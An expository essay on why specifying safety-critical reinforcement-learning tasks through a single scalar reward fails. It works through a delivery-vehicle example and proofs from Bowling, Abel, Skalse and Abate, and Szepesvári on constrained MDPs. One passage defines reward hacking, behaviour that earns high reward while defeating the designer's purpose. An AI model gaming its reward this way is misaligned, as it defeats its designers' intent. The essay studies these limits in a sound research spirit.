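# Why reward-only specification makes reinforcement learning hard to use in safety-critical systems

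## Rewards, requirements and safety-critical systems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on the field, says the method is distinctive because the agent has to find good actions without being shown them and because an action may affect rewards that arrive much later.

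Engineers like reinforcement learning because scoring a result is often easier than producing it. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) points out that a designer who can rate solutions does not need to know any, so the trained system can outdo the people who built it. A Go program did so in 2016. Vehicles, drones and power grids are harder cases because they must also respect prohibitions, limits on how often something may happen, rules about the order of events, and laws. Whether a single reward number can express all these requirements depends on how it is used in training.

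### How an agent learns from reward

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, explain the parts of a Markov decision process with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The state is the robot's current situation, which they simplify to a high or low battery. The robot's possible actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. For example, a search begun on a low battery leaves it low with probability β and drains it completely with probability 1 − β. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 each time someone has to rescue the robot.

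A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

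J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

In the formula, the return of one run of the policy is the sum of the rewards r_t at each step t, each multiplied by γ^t. E is the average return over all the runs that chance could produce. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1; it makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite when a run never ends. Roy gives the rule of thumb that the agent effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so γ = 0.99 means a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

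A computer can work out the best policy for the can-collecting robot exactly. In larger problems, a neural network represents the policy. A typical training algorithm runs the current policy, compares what followed each action with what it had predicted, and makes the actions that did better than predicted more likely. This takes many repetitions. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, trained a simulated delivery drone for 20 million steps.

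The reward is the algorithm's only information about which outcomes are good. In the robot example, the −3 for a rescue therefore cancels out the reward for collecting three cans. The person who has to fetch the robot might have chosen a larger penalty.

### Safety-critical systems and what they must do

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, destroy property, end a mission or break the law. Before testing their drone, Senczyszyn and colleagues listed the losses they wanted to prevent: death or injury, property damage, loss of the drone, and mission failure. The drone also had to fly no faster than 15 metres per second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and put its package down within half a metre of the target.

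Each of these limits is a requirement, a statement of what a system must or must not do that someone can check regardless of how the system was built. An inspector could measure all three without knowing whether the drone's controller came from reinforcement learning or from a textbook on control theory. A penalty of ten points per near miss is not a requirement, because a flight with near misses scores lower but doesn't violate anything.

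Reward-only specification means stating everything wanted of an agent through one scalar reward (a single number per step), with no separate constraints, rules or safeguards. The reward function then "implicitly defines all objectives, including safety", as Senczyszyn and colleagues put it. The best-known alternative is the constrained MDP, which Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write in this form:

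maximise E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ] over policies π

subject to E[ Σ γ^t C_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ] ≤ d_i for every i

Here R is the reward, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, each C_i is a cost function that counts one kind of unwanted event, and d_i is the upper limit on its expected total. A policy must stay within these limits however much reward it could gain by exceeding them, whereas if the reward only included a penalty for unwanted events, enough reward elsewhere could make up for them.

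### A delivery vehicle with five requirements

Suppose a company wants to train an automated vehicle to deliver parcels in a town. The company has five requirements, each of a different kind, and a designer first tries giving each one a term in the reward.

| Requirement | Kind | Term in the first reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never hit a person | Prohibition | −1,000 for hitting a person |
| Leave the lane in at most 1% of time steps | Limit on frequency | −2 for each step outside the lane |
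| Stop at a stop sign before entering the junction | Order of events | −50 for entering without having stopped |
| Arrive soon | Goal with degrees of success | −1 for every step before arrival |
| Do not cross a double solid line, except to avoid a collision | Traffic rule with an exception | −20 for crossing the line |

With ten steps to the second, the reward at each step until arrival is

r_t = −1 − 1000·h_t − 2·l_t − 50·s_t − 20·d_t

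where h_t, l_t, s_t and d_t equal 1 if the vehicle hits a person, is outside its lane, runs a stop sign or crosses a double line at step t, and 0 otherwise.

The numbers are invented, but current driving models typically use a weighted linear combination of this sort, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). The reward in *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (2024), for example, has five weighted terms, for anticipated risk, speed along the planned route, position in the lane, speeding and collisions.

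By writing down this line the designer has made several decisions, and has evidence for none of them.

Because a delivery run ends, we can add up its rewards without discounting for now. The penalty for hitting a person equals the penalty for 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving. A policy that adds an extra 1% chance of hitting someone to save slightly more than one second therefore earns a higher expected return than one that does not. Presumably no designer wants that. Raising the penalty to a million lowers the acceptable risk to one in 100,000 per second saved, but the reward function still implies an acceptable risk that nobody chose deliberately.

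On a clear road, the best policy under this reward is to run every stop sign. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes and accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared loses four seconds by stopping, and six if it also stands still for two. The six-second delay reduces the reward by 60 points, which is more than the 50-point penalty for running the sign. The designer could double the penalty to 100, but then ten ignored stop signs would count as much as hitting one person.

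The formula does not include the 1% figure for the lane. With a weight of −2, leaving the lane is worthwhile whenever each step outside saves more than two steps of travel, and how often that happens depends on the streets. The same weight might result in a figure well under 1% in a quiet suburb and far over 1% in a street full of double-parked vans.

The double-line rule allows crossing to avoid a collision but not for convenience. The reward only subtracts 20 points, equivalent to two seconds, for any crossing, so overtaking a slow tractor across the line increases the reward. The reward also has no term for hitting a parked van, because none of the five requirements covers such a collision. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) handles the same situation by ranking the rules. The rule against collisions ranks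 above the rule against crossing, so the vehicle swerves over the line to miss an obstacle it cannot stop for. If an oncoming car occupies the other lane, a more detailed ranking keeps the vehicle in its own lane, where it hits the obstacle but does not cause an accident for which it would be at fault.

The rule for when a run ends can also change which behaviour earns the highest return. Berducci and Grosu end a run as soon as the agent violates a safety requirement. This does no harm in their set-up, where the reward is 1 for safely reaching the target and 0 otherwise. With the delivery vehicle's reward, however, the same rule would stop the −1 per step at the collision. If the vehicle had more than about 100 seconds still to drive, it would earn a higher return by hitting a person at once than by completing the trip.

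The other is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a vehicle that stays parked forever receives −1 per step, a discounted total of −100. A five-minute trip of 3,000 steps also totals −100, to within a hundred-billionth, before any penalties. The best policy is therefore to stay in the depot, since driving risks penalties and gains practically nothing. At γ = 0.9999, parking totals −10,000 and the trip about −2,600, so driving makes sense again.

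Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes similar problems from wrong reward weights in a fleet of drones that serve as flying base stations for a wireless network. Too much weight on service makes the drones waste energy, too much on saving energy makes them serve users poorly, and weak safety penalties may let the learned policy break its constraints.

### How many requirements driving involves

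With five requirements, the designer has to choose four ratios between weights, since multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best. Real driving involves many more requirements. Censi and colleagues worked at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, where the production code used about 15 rules for a limited operating area. They estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. Berducci and Grosu cite that work when they write that realistic applications involve more than 200 requirements, which slightly overstates the estimate. The figure is one company's estimate, not a count, but it is good enough for an order of magnitude. With 200 requirements, the designer would have to choose 199 ratios.

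According to *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), the traffic-rule terms in published driving rewards deal mainly with the speed limit and staying in the lane. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts the terms it found into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules. It criticises the way designers add these terms together and the terms' failure to account for the driving context.

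Requirements can also conflict, even in very small problems. Berducci and Grosu use a cart that balances a pole and must reach a target beyond a hanging obstacle. A perfectly upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the cart has to let the pole tip, pass underneath and recover. This breaks the comfort requirement to keep the pole upright and risks dropping it. They resolve the conflict by ranking safety first, then reaching the target, then comfort.

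### Three difficulties

The case for using a single reward rests on Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising the expected "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward, is a good way to think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Sutton and Barto support it mainly with examples, such as a walking robot, a maze and a game of chess, but examples cannot show that every goal fits. In the same chapter, they set readers the exercise of looking for tasks that the MDP framework fails to represent usefully. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives exact conditions on preferences under which the hypothesis is true.

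Even if the reward hypothesis is true, it guarantees only that a reward for the delivery vehicle exists. Safety engineers would still need to find that reward and a way to check the vehicle trained on it. Reward-only specification can therefore fail because no suitable reward exists, because engineers can't find it, or because they can't check the trained vehicle.

Reward-only specification fails at the outset if no suitable reward exists. Suppose the vehicle's state records only position and speed. A vehicle that creeps into the junction after a full stop and one that merely slowed down can then be in the same state and take the same action. A Markov reward depends only on the latest state and action, so it must give both vehicles the same value. (The −50 in the table is possible only if the state also records whether the vehicle has stopped.) Only a mathematical proof can establish that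 no reward will work, because however many sets of weights fail, an untried set might succeed. Such a proof applies only to the model it covers, and a suitable reward may still exist if the state includes more information or a different class of rewards is allowed.

Designers may also be unable to find a suitable reward in practice, even if one exists. Roy explains that designers write a reward with certain scenarios in mind, but the agent ends up in others, where the same reward can be counterproductive. Correcting the reward is difficult too, because rewards accumulate over time, discounting distorts them, and the terms compete. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to do so and still lose the game. This would be reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high reward while defeating the designer's purpose. Evidence on how hard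 rewards are to design comes from simulation experiments, audits of published reward functions, and studies of the people who write them. The experiments show how much trained agents' behaviour depends on how the reward's terms are weighted and on what the reward leaves out, but each is direct evidence only about the task it used. Audits can find a bad reward on paper but do not measure how often a trained agent would exploit it.

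Finally, even with a good reward, a designer may be unable to show that the trained agent meets the requirements. Senczyszyn and colleagues contrast learned policies with conventional controllers, which engineers divide into modules such as perception, path planning and motor control and verify one at a time. A neural network that turns observations directly into actions has no such modules to verify separately. It may fail in situations that training never reached, or only when conditions in the field differ from those in the simulator. Their method searches systematically for hazards, but they state that it cannot give formal guarantees for arbitrary neural policies. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a process in which engineers first write down the safety requirements separately, check which of them would be hard to encode in the reward, and only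 then train and test the agent.

The most informative evidence comes from deployed systems, where operators' choices show which safeguards they kept outside the reward, and from safety-assurance and legal documents, which set out what a developer has to demonstrate. In simulation, a single run in which the delivery vehicle hits a pedestrian proves that it violates its first requirement, but even a million runs without a collision do not rule one out.

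## Proofs about which goals a scalar reward can express

Since 2021, researchers have published several proofs that scalar rewards cannot express some goals, but they define a goal in different ways. Some define it as a ranking of possible courses of events, some as a division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and some as a ranking of all policies from best to worst. Whether a reward can express a goal depends heavily on which of these the designer has in mind.

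### The five axioms

Bowling and colleagues start from a designer's preferences over histories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent observed and did. Because no policy fully controls what happens, the designer has to compare gambles over histories, such as a 99% chance of a clean delivery and a 1% chance of a scraped kerb. They prove that a Markov reward can rank all such gambles as the designer does if and only if the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of these come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

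Completeness requires the designer, given any two gambles, to prefer one or be indifferent between them, which rules out having no view. The parcel company must, for example, compare a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a cyclist with a 2% rise in late deliveries of medicine.

Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A reasonable committee rule can violate this, such as the company preferring whichever of two routes does better on at least two of three measures.

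| Route | Rank on collision risk | Rank on delay | Rank on noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose someone prefers route A to C, C to B, and B to A. No scalar reward can express these preferences, because A's expected return would have to be higher than itself.

Independence concerns mixtures. If the designer prefers A to B, then a coin toss between A and some third gamble C must also be better than the same coin toss between B and C. Suppose the company prefers a slow route with no chance of injury to a fast route with a tiny chance, because it values being able to rule injuries out. Now add a 50% chance that a storm disables the sensors, in which case the vehicle makes the same emergency stop, with the same risk of injury, on either route. The company can no longer rule out an injury and may switch to the fast route. Independence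 forbids the switch, since the routes still differ only when there is no storm. Economists know this pattern as the Allais paradox. (Constrained MDPs violate independence too, and continuity as well.)

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a prompt delivery, B is a late one, and C is the death of a pedestrian. Then there must be some nonzero probability of death at which a prompt delivery with that risk is as good as a late delivery without it. The rule "never hit a person", taken literally, allows no such probability, so it violates continuity.

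In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) formalize this literal view by assuming an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. They prove that a reward with two components can represent such preferences, while a single number cannot. The agent first compares policies by their probability of staying safe, and compares their expected return from everything else only if those probabilities tie.

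Few companies could accept this, because every trip carries some risk and the vehicle would stay in the depot. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals which allow no trade-off at all may be uncommon in practice, and that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. The second point can be shown for a finite MDP without discounting in which a collision ends the run. Such an MDP has finitely many deterministic policies (those that pick one definite action in each state), so there is a smallest non-zero difference δ between any two collision probabilities and a largest difference D between any two returns from everything else. A collision penalty above D/δ then ranks all the deterministic policies correctly. A suitable reward therefore exists for a fixed town, but it is difficult to find because δ depends on the town and the vehicle, may be tiny, and is unknown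 in advance.

Temporal γ-indifference is Bowling and colleagues' own addition. Write t·A for a step t followed by the gamble A, and u for the designer's utility, the number that represents how good a gamble is. The axiom then amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step t. Putting the same step in front of two gambles may shrink the difference between them but must never reverse their order. The stop sign breaks this axiom when the state doesn't record whether the vehicle has stopped. Let A be entering the junction and B be waiting. After a full stop the designer prefers A, and after a rolling approach the designer prefers B. However the designer ranks A and B by themselves, one of these two first steps reverses the order. Recording the stop in the state removes the conflict.

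When all five axioms hold, there is a reward r, unique apart from its scale, such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every step t and history h. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing r, but it requires the designer's break-even probabilities, including the ones that involve a death. Few designers could supply those with confidence.

Their revised paper links to a formalisation of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject an axiom or the definition of a goal as a preference over histories.

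### Rewards that depend on the whole history

The four classical axioms already guarantee a reward of a kind, without temporal γ-indifference. They give every history h a utility u(h), so the designer can reward each step by the change it makes:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by the step t. When we add up these rewards over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. An agent that maximises the expected sum therefore does what the designer wants in every situation, including at stop signs.

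This helps little in practice, because to write the reward down, the designer needs a utility for every possible history, which is the information that was missing. If a vehicle could experience only ten different things at each step, a five-minute trip of 3,000 steps would have 10^3000 possible histories. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. Learning is also harder, because it relies on situations that recur, and two complete histories almost never match. This is one reason why *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies only Markov rewards. Designers can compromise by storing a few relevant facts about the past, as reward machines do.

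### Tasks with no Markov reward

Abel and colleagues define a task in several ways. The simplest is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses such a task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return from the starting state than every unacceptable one. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to have equal expected returns. Abel and colleagues prove that for some environments, there are tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

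Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern. For example, a robot visits two cooling pumps in turn and switches each one on or off. Exactly one pump should run, because the plant overheats with none running and the power supply fails with both. The state records only which pump the robot is at. Let the rewards for "on" and "off" be a and b at the first pump, and c and d at the second.

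| First pump | Second pump | Return from one round | Acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On | Off | a + γd | Yes |
| Off | On | b + γc | Yes |
| On | On | a + γc | No |
| Off | Off | b + γd | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy had a higher return than each unacceptable one, the first sum would be larger. The sums are equal for every choice of a, b, c and d, so no choice can produce that ranking. Repeating the round doesn't change this, because it multiplies all four returns by the same factor.

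Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not help either. This follows from a fact their reward-design algorithm relies on, that any policy that is not yet optimal can be improved by changing its action in a single state. A chain of such changes leads from any acceptable policy to the best one, and every policy along the chain must be acceptable, since it is better than an acceptable policy. It must therefore be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. "On, off" and "off, on" fail this condition because they differ in two states and both policies in between are unacceptable.

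The same argument shows that a scalar reward cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, another of the paper's examples. "Always north" and "always east" differ in every cell, and every policy that combines them goes north in some cells and east in others.

Adding memory to the state removes both counterexamples. If the state at the second pump includes the first pump's setting, the designer can give one point of reward when the two settings differ. On the grid, the state needs to include the agent's previous move. Bowling and colleagues classify the XOR task as a violation of temporal γ-indifference, the axiom that the stop-sign example also violates.

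A designer may also want only one acceptable policy and not care how the others score. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any single deterministic policy has a reward that makes it optimal. For instance, the designer can give a reward of 1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. In the pump example, a = d = 1 and b = c = 0 would work. This requires the designer to know an acceptable policy already, which removes much of the appeal of reinforcement learning.

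Abel and colleagues give another counterexample in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies have identical returns under every reward, so no reward can favor one over the other. Bowling and colleagues do not consider this a failure of reward. Under their definition, a designer has no grounds for preferring one of two policies that produce the same histories. That is reasonable for a goal but less so for a safety requirement, because an inspector may well want to know what a controller would do in an emergency that never occurs in the simulator.

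### Testing whether a reward exists

For a small and fully known environment, a computer can decide whether a task has a Markov reward. Abel and colleagues first calculate how often each policy takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. A policy's expected return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the corresponding rewards. Requiring acceptable policies to beat unacceptable ones by a margin ε therefore gives a set of linear inequalities, and linear programming finds the rewards that maximise ε. If the largest possible ε is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task. The test only needs to compare each acceptable policy with the unacceptable policies that differ from it in one state.

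The test runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, but the input includes a list of the acceptable policies. A ten-by-ten grid with four moves per cell has 4^100 deterministic policies, about 10^60, so writing out the list is usually impractical. The test also needs the exact transition probabilities. These requirements make it useful for studying toy problems but not for designing a vehicle.

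Abel and colleagues estimated how often no reward function can express a task. For each setting they drew 200 random tasks, usually with two acceptable policies in an environment of four states and three actions. In nearly every setting there were some tasks that no reward could express, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They conclude that such inexpressible tasks are not confined to contrived examples.

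This experiment is weak evidence about safety requirements. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies, and so 3,240 pairs, of which only 324 differ in a single state. If the agent can reach every state, all the other pairs must fail, so at least nine in ten pairs picked at random will fail. Real requirements have more structure than random pairs. For example, "Never take action x in state y" accepts every policy that avoids x in y. A reward of −1 for taking x in y and 0 for everything else expresses this requirement exactly, provided that every policy can lead to y. We cannot tell from the experiment how many of the 200 or so rules of the road would pass the test.

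### One task in several environments

A vehicle usually has to work in environments other than the one it trained in. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both.

The proof uses two buildings, each with two rooms. In both, an agent starts in a random room and should press the left button in room 1 and the right button in room 2. In the first building, the left button keeps the agent where it is and the right button moves it to the other room. An agent that follows this rule ends up staying in room 1, so a reward of +1 for room 1 and −1 for room 2 expresses the task. In the second building, the buttons have the opposite effects. The same behaviour now leads to room 2, so the reward has to be reversed.

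This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. Rewarding the action of pressing the correct button would work in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on the action, but have not proved it. The restriction matters less for driving, where rewards mostly score results, such as speed, lane position and collisions, rather than actions.

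A reward that expresses the requirements in the simulator may therefore fail to express them on the street. The requirements stay the same, but braking has a different effect on ice, so the reward may favour a different policy there. Abel and colleagues conclude that a designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. That goes somewhat further than the theorem, which establishes only that some tasks have this problem. If engineers can list the possible environments in advance, they can put the inequalities for all of them into one linear program and find a common reward if one exists. This would cover the wet and icy roads they modelled, but not a surface they did not anticipate. A separate requirement to stay 0.25 metres from obstacles, by contrast, means the same thing on any surface.

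### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate set a higher standard by defining a task as a ranking of all policies, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. A reward that correctly identifies only the best policy might rank a dangerous imperfect policy above a harmless one. The higher standard seems more relevant to safety-critical systems, because the deployed policy will be imperfect.

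The first case is an agent with several objectives, each with its own reward. Suppose a drone carries defibrillators to two districts. Always favouring the north saves 10 minutes per emergency there and none in the south, and always favouring the south does the reverse. Dividing its time evenly saves 5 minutes in each. A health service that judges the drone by its worst-served district ranks the even policy first. If the two rewards are combined into one using weights w_N and w_S, the three policies earn 10w_N, 10w_S and 5w_N + 5w_S. The last figure is the average of the other two, so it can't exceed both, and no choice of weights ranks the even policy strictly first.

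Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities, worst-case objectives, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum for another.

Having many objectives therefore does not by itself prevent a scalar reward from expressing a goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that, in animals, a fixed formula can merge hunger, thirst and other drives into one number, and the state can include weights that change with the context. A drive that only has to be met up to a certain minimum is harder to express this way because it can violate independence, and many safety requirements have the same form.

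Scalar rewards also have trouble expressing attitudes to risk. An agent that maximises expected return prefers a 50% chance of 11 points, worth 5.5 on average, to a certain 5. A cautious designer might want it to take the certain 5. Economists describe such caution with a concave function of the total, where each additional point counts for less than the one before. The designer would like a new reward whose return always equals that function of the old return. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is. In that case, if two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return must be a multiple of the other plus a constant, so the function cannot be curved. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how many points the agent already has, and the state does not record that.

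The result has two conditions. It covers all conceivable trajectories, including those that cannot happen in a given environment, and Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment the designer can transform the return at will. It also keeps the discount factor fixed. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from step to step, which makes room for at least one cautious designer. If the rewards are non-negative and G is their undiscounted sum, the concave utility u = 1 − e^(−αG), with α > 0, satisfies

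u(t·h) = [1 − e^(−αr(t))] + e^(−αr(t)) · u(h)

This has the form that their theorem requires, with γ(t) = e^(−αr(t)).

When a Markov reward cannot express a risk-sensitive goal, the fault sometimes seems to lie more with the goal than with the reward. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1. Its designer wants to maximise the average total minus λ times the variance. If the agent always chooses the 1, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it received by chance, the total is always 1. For λ above 2 the designer prefers the second policy, so an agent that has received 1 must then choose the action worth 0. No Markov reward produces this behaviour unless the state includes the first result.

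Skalse and Abate call their third class modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A safety engineer might want a drone always to be able to reach a landing site on its remaining battery, or a vehicle never to enter a state from which it could crash within moments. Such rules leave a margin for error if the simulator underestimates the danger.

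Whether the agent can get back to its starting state depends on the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the modal task, but no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the task never depended on the environment. Constructing the reward for a given environment means listing every state from which the agent can get back to the start. Skalse and Abate consider this contrary to the point of reinforcement learning, which is to act well in unknown environments. An operator with a good map and a good model of the battery might disagree and do the calculation, but would have to repeat it for every new map.

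### The dispute over whether reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) goes further than the reward hypothesis by proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social skills, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One of its examples is a squirrel that acts to maximise the food it eats. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) replies that agents with several separate rewards are a better foundation for general intelligence, partly because a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour. Skalse and Abate contrast their own proofs with this reply, which they say is supported by qualitative arguments and biological evidence.

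The two sides are only partly arguing about the same thing. Silver and his co-authors could be right about where abilities come from even if no reward can express some safety requirements, since an agent might become very capable by maximising a reward that ignores stop signs. If every requirement did have a suitable reward, designers might still fail to find it, so Vamplew and colleagues could still be right about the danger.

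*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions the completeness axiom and suggests that some values may have no common measure. It borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang: a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass. The same may be true of happiness and justice. Similarly, a delivery company may have no common measure for weighing the filming of people in the street against a slightly lower risk of hitting them.

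The company need not have a complete ranking in advance, even though the vehicle has to do something and whatever it does will amount to some trade-off. The company could leave certain decisions to a regulator or a human operator, whereas a reward function has to assign a value to every case. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan do not want to abandon reward, but they ask designers to be aware of what the five axioms commit them to and to consider other ways of stating goals.

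*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares ten other ways of specifying a goal with a Markov reward and rates eight of them as more expressive, including constrained objectives, risk-sensitive objectives and temporal logic. Most of the eight still allow dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Much of reinforcement learning relies on this method. Skalse and Abate also list existing algorithms for multi-objective, risk-sensitive and some modal tasks.

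A defender of the single reward can fairly answer that when a company's own preferences break the axioms, they are irrational and designers should correct them. A company that discovers a cycle in its preferences between routes, for example, can revise them. But it cannot revise a speed limit or a statutory cap on risk, which binds the company whether or not it satisfies independence. Bowling and colleagues make a milder version of the defender's argument. Psychologists have found that people often violate the classical axioms, but how people behave in pursuit of a goal is a separate matter from whether they can state the goal rationally.

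## Proofs about limits on harm and penalties for harm

Some safety requirements permit a limited amount of harm. For example, the delivery vehicle may leave its lane in up to 1% of time steps. A constrained MDP expresses such a requirement directly, as a limit d on expected harm. A designer who wants to use a single reward must instead maximise expected reward minus λ times expected harm, where λ is the penalty weight. Even with the right λ, the two problems do not in general have the same solution.

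### A limit that no fixed weight reproduces

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows this with an example that has only two states, left and right. We can picture them as the two sides of a busy road. Three-quarters of runs start on the left, where the agent either stays and earns nothing or crosses and earns 1 point. The other quarter start on the right, where the agent can only stay and earns 1 point. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. Each crossing is one unit of harm, and crossings must on average be no more frequent than starts on the right, which makes the limit 0.25 crossings per run. (Szepesvári writes the limit as a condition on a second reward, but it comes to the same thing.)

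Let p be the probability that the agent stays when it starts on the left. Then

expected reward = 0.25 + 0.75(1 − p)

expected harm = 0.75(1 − p)

Harm stays within 0.25 only if p is at least 2/3. Reward falls as p rises, so the best permitted policy stays with probability exactly 2/3 and earns 0.5 points on average. With a penalty in place of the limit, the agent maximises

expected reward − λ · expected harm = 0.25 + 0.75(1 − p)(1 − λ)

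| What the designer sets | Best policy | Expected reward | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ below 1 | Always cross | 1 | 0.75 |
| λ exactly 1 | All policies tie | 0.25 to 1 | 0 to 0.75 |
| λ above 1 | Always stay | 0.25 | 0 |
| A limit of 0.25 on harm | Stay with probability 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the penalty weight λ is below 1, the agent always breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, the agent stays off the road, which is safe but gives up half of the reward that the limit would have allowed. If λ is exactly 1, every policy scores equally well, including the one that always crosses. A fixed weight can therefore keep the agent safe in this example, but no fixed weight reliably gives the best policy within the limit.

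An MDP with a single reward always has a deterministic policy among its best ones. Under a limit on harm, the best policy may have to choose some actions at random. A reward with a weighted penalty for harm can then at best make that policy tie with deterministic policies that are too cautious or too harmful. The policy needs little randomness, since Szepesvári cites a result from Eitan Altman's book on constrained MDPs that n limits never require random choices in more than n states.

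In the two-state example, a bad weight above 1 only wastes reward. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring task where the problem is worse. An agent, such as a drone, has a base and two regions to watch. From the base it must fly to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. If it chooses between its two options by tossing a fair coin at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place, which meets the requirements exactly.

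The drone now earns 1 point per step at the base and a fixed weight per step in each of the two regions. If one region has a higher weight, the best policies ignore the other in the long run. If the weights are equal and below 1, the best policies spend half of the time at the base, so the two regions can't each get the third they need. If the weights are equal and above 1, the drone settles permanently in one region. If both are exactly 1, all policies earn the same reward again. No choice of weights ensures that the trained drone watches both regions.

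### Objections to random choices

Few safety engineers would be happy with a vehicle that crosses a road when a random number falls below one third. Szepesvári says randomisation is "too hard to sell" in many applications, including autonomous driving. A fixed sequence of pseudorandom numbers would let investigators replay an accident, but they would still have trouble explaining why the vehicle crossed that time or who should be held responsible.

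However, ruling out random choices can reduce the reward. In the road example, the only deterministic policy within the limit is to stay, so the company loses half of the attainable reward. A suitable policy is also harder to find. If random choices are allowed, a computer can solve a finite, known constrained MDP as a linear program. But just deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

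Szepesvári explains the proof, which comes from a paper by Eugene Feinberg. It uses the classic hard problem of deciding whether a map of N towns with one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state, each road becomes an action, and every departure from the home town earns 1 point. A deterministic policy that comes home every N steps has a return of exactly 1/(1 − γ^N). An upper and a lower limit on the return can together require exactly this value. Any deterministic policy that satisfies both limits solves the round-trip problem, so an efficient way to check whether such a policy exists would also be an efficient way to check whether such a round trip exists.

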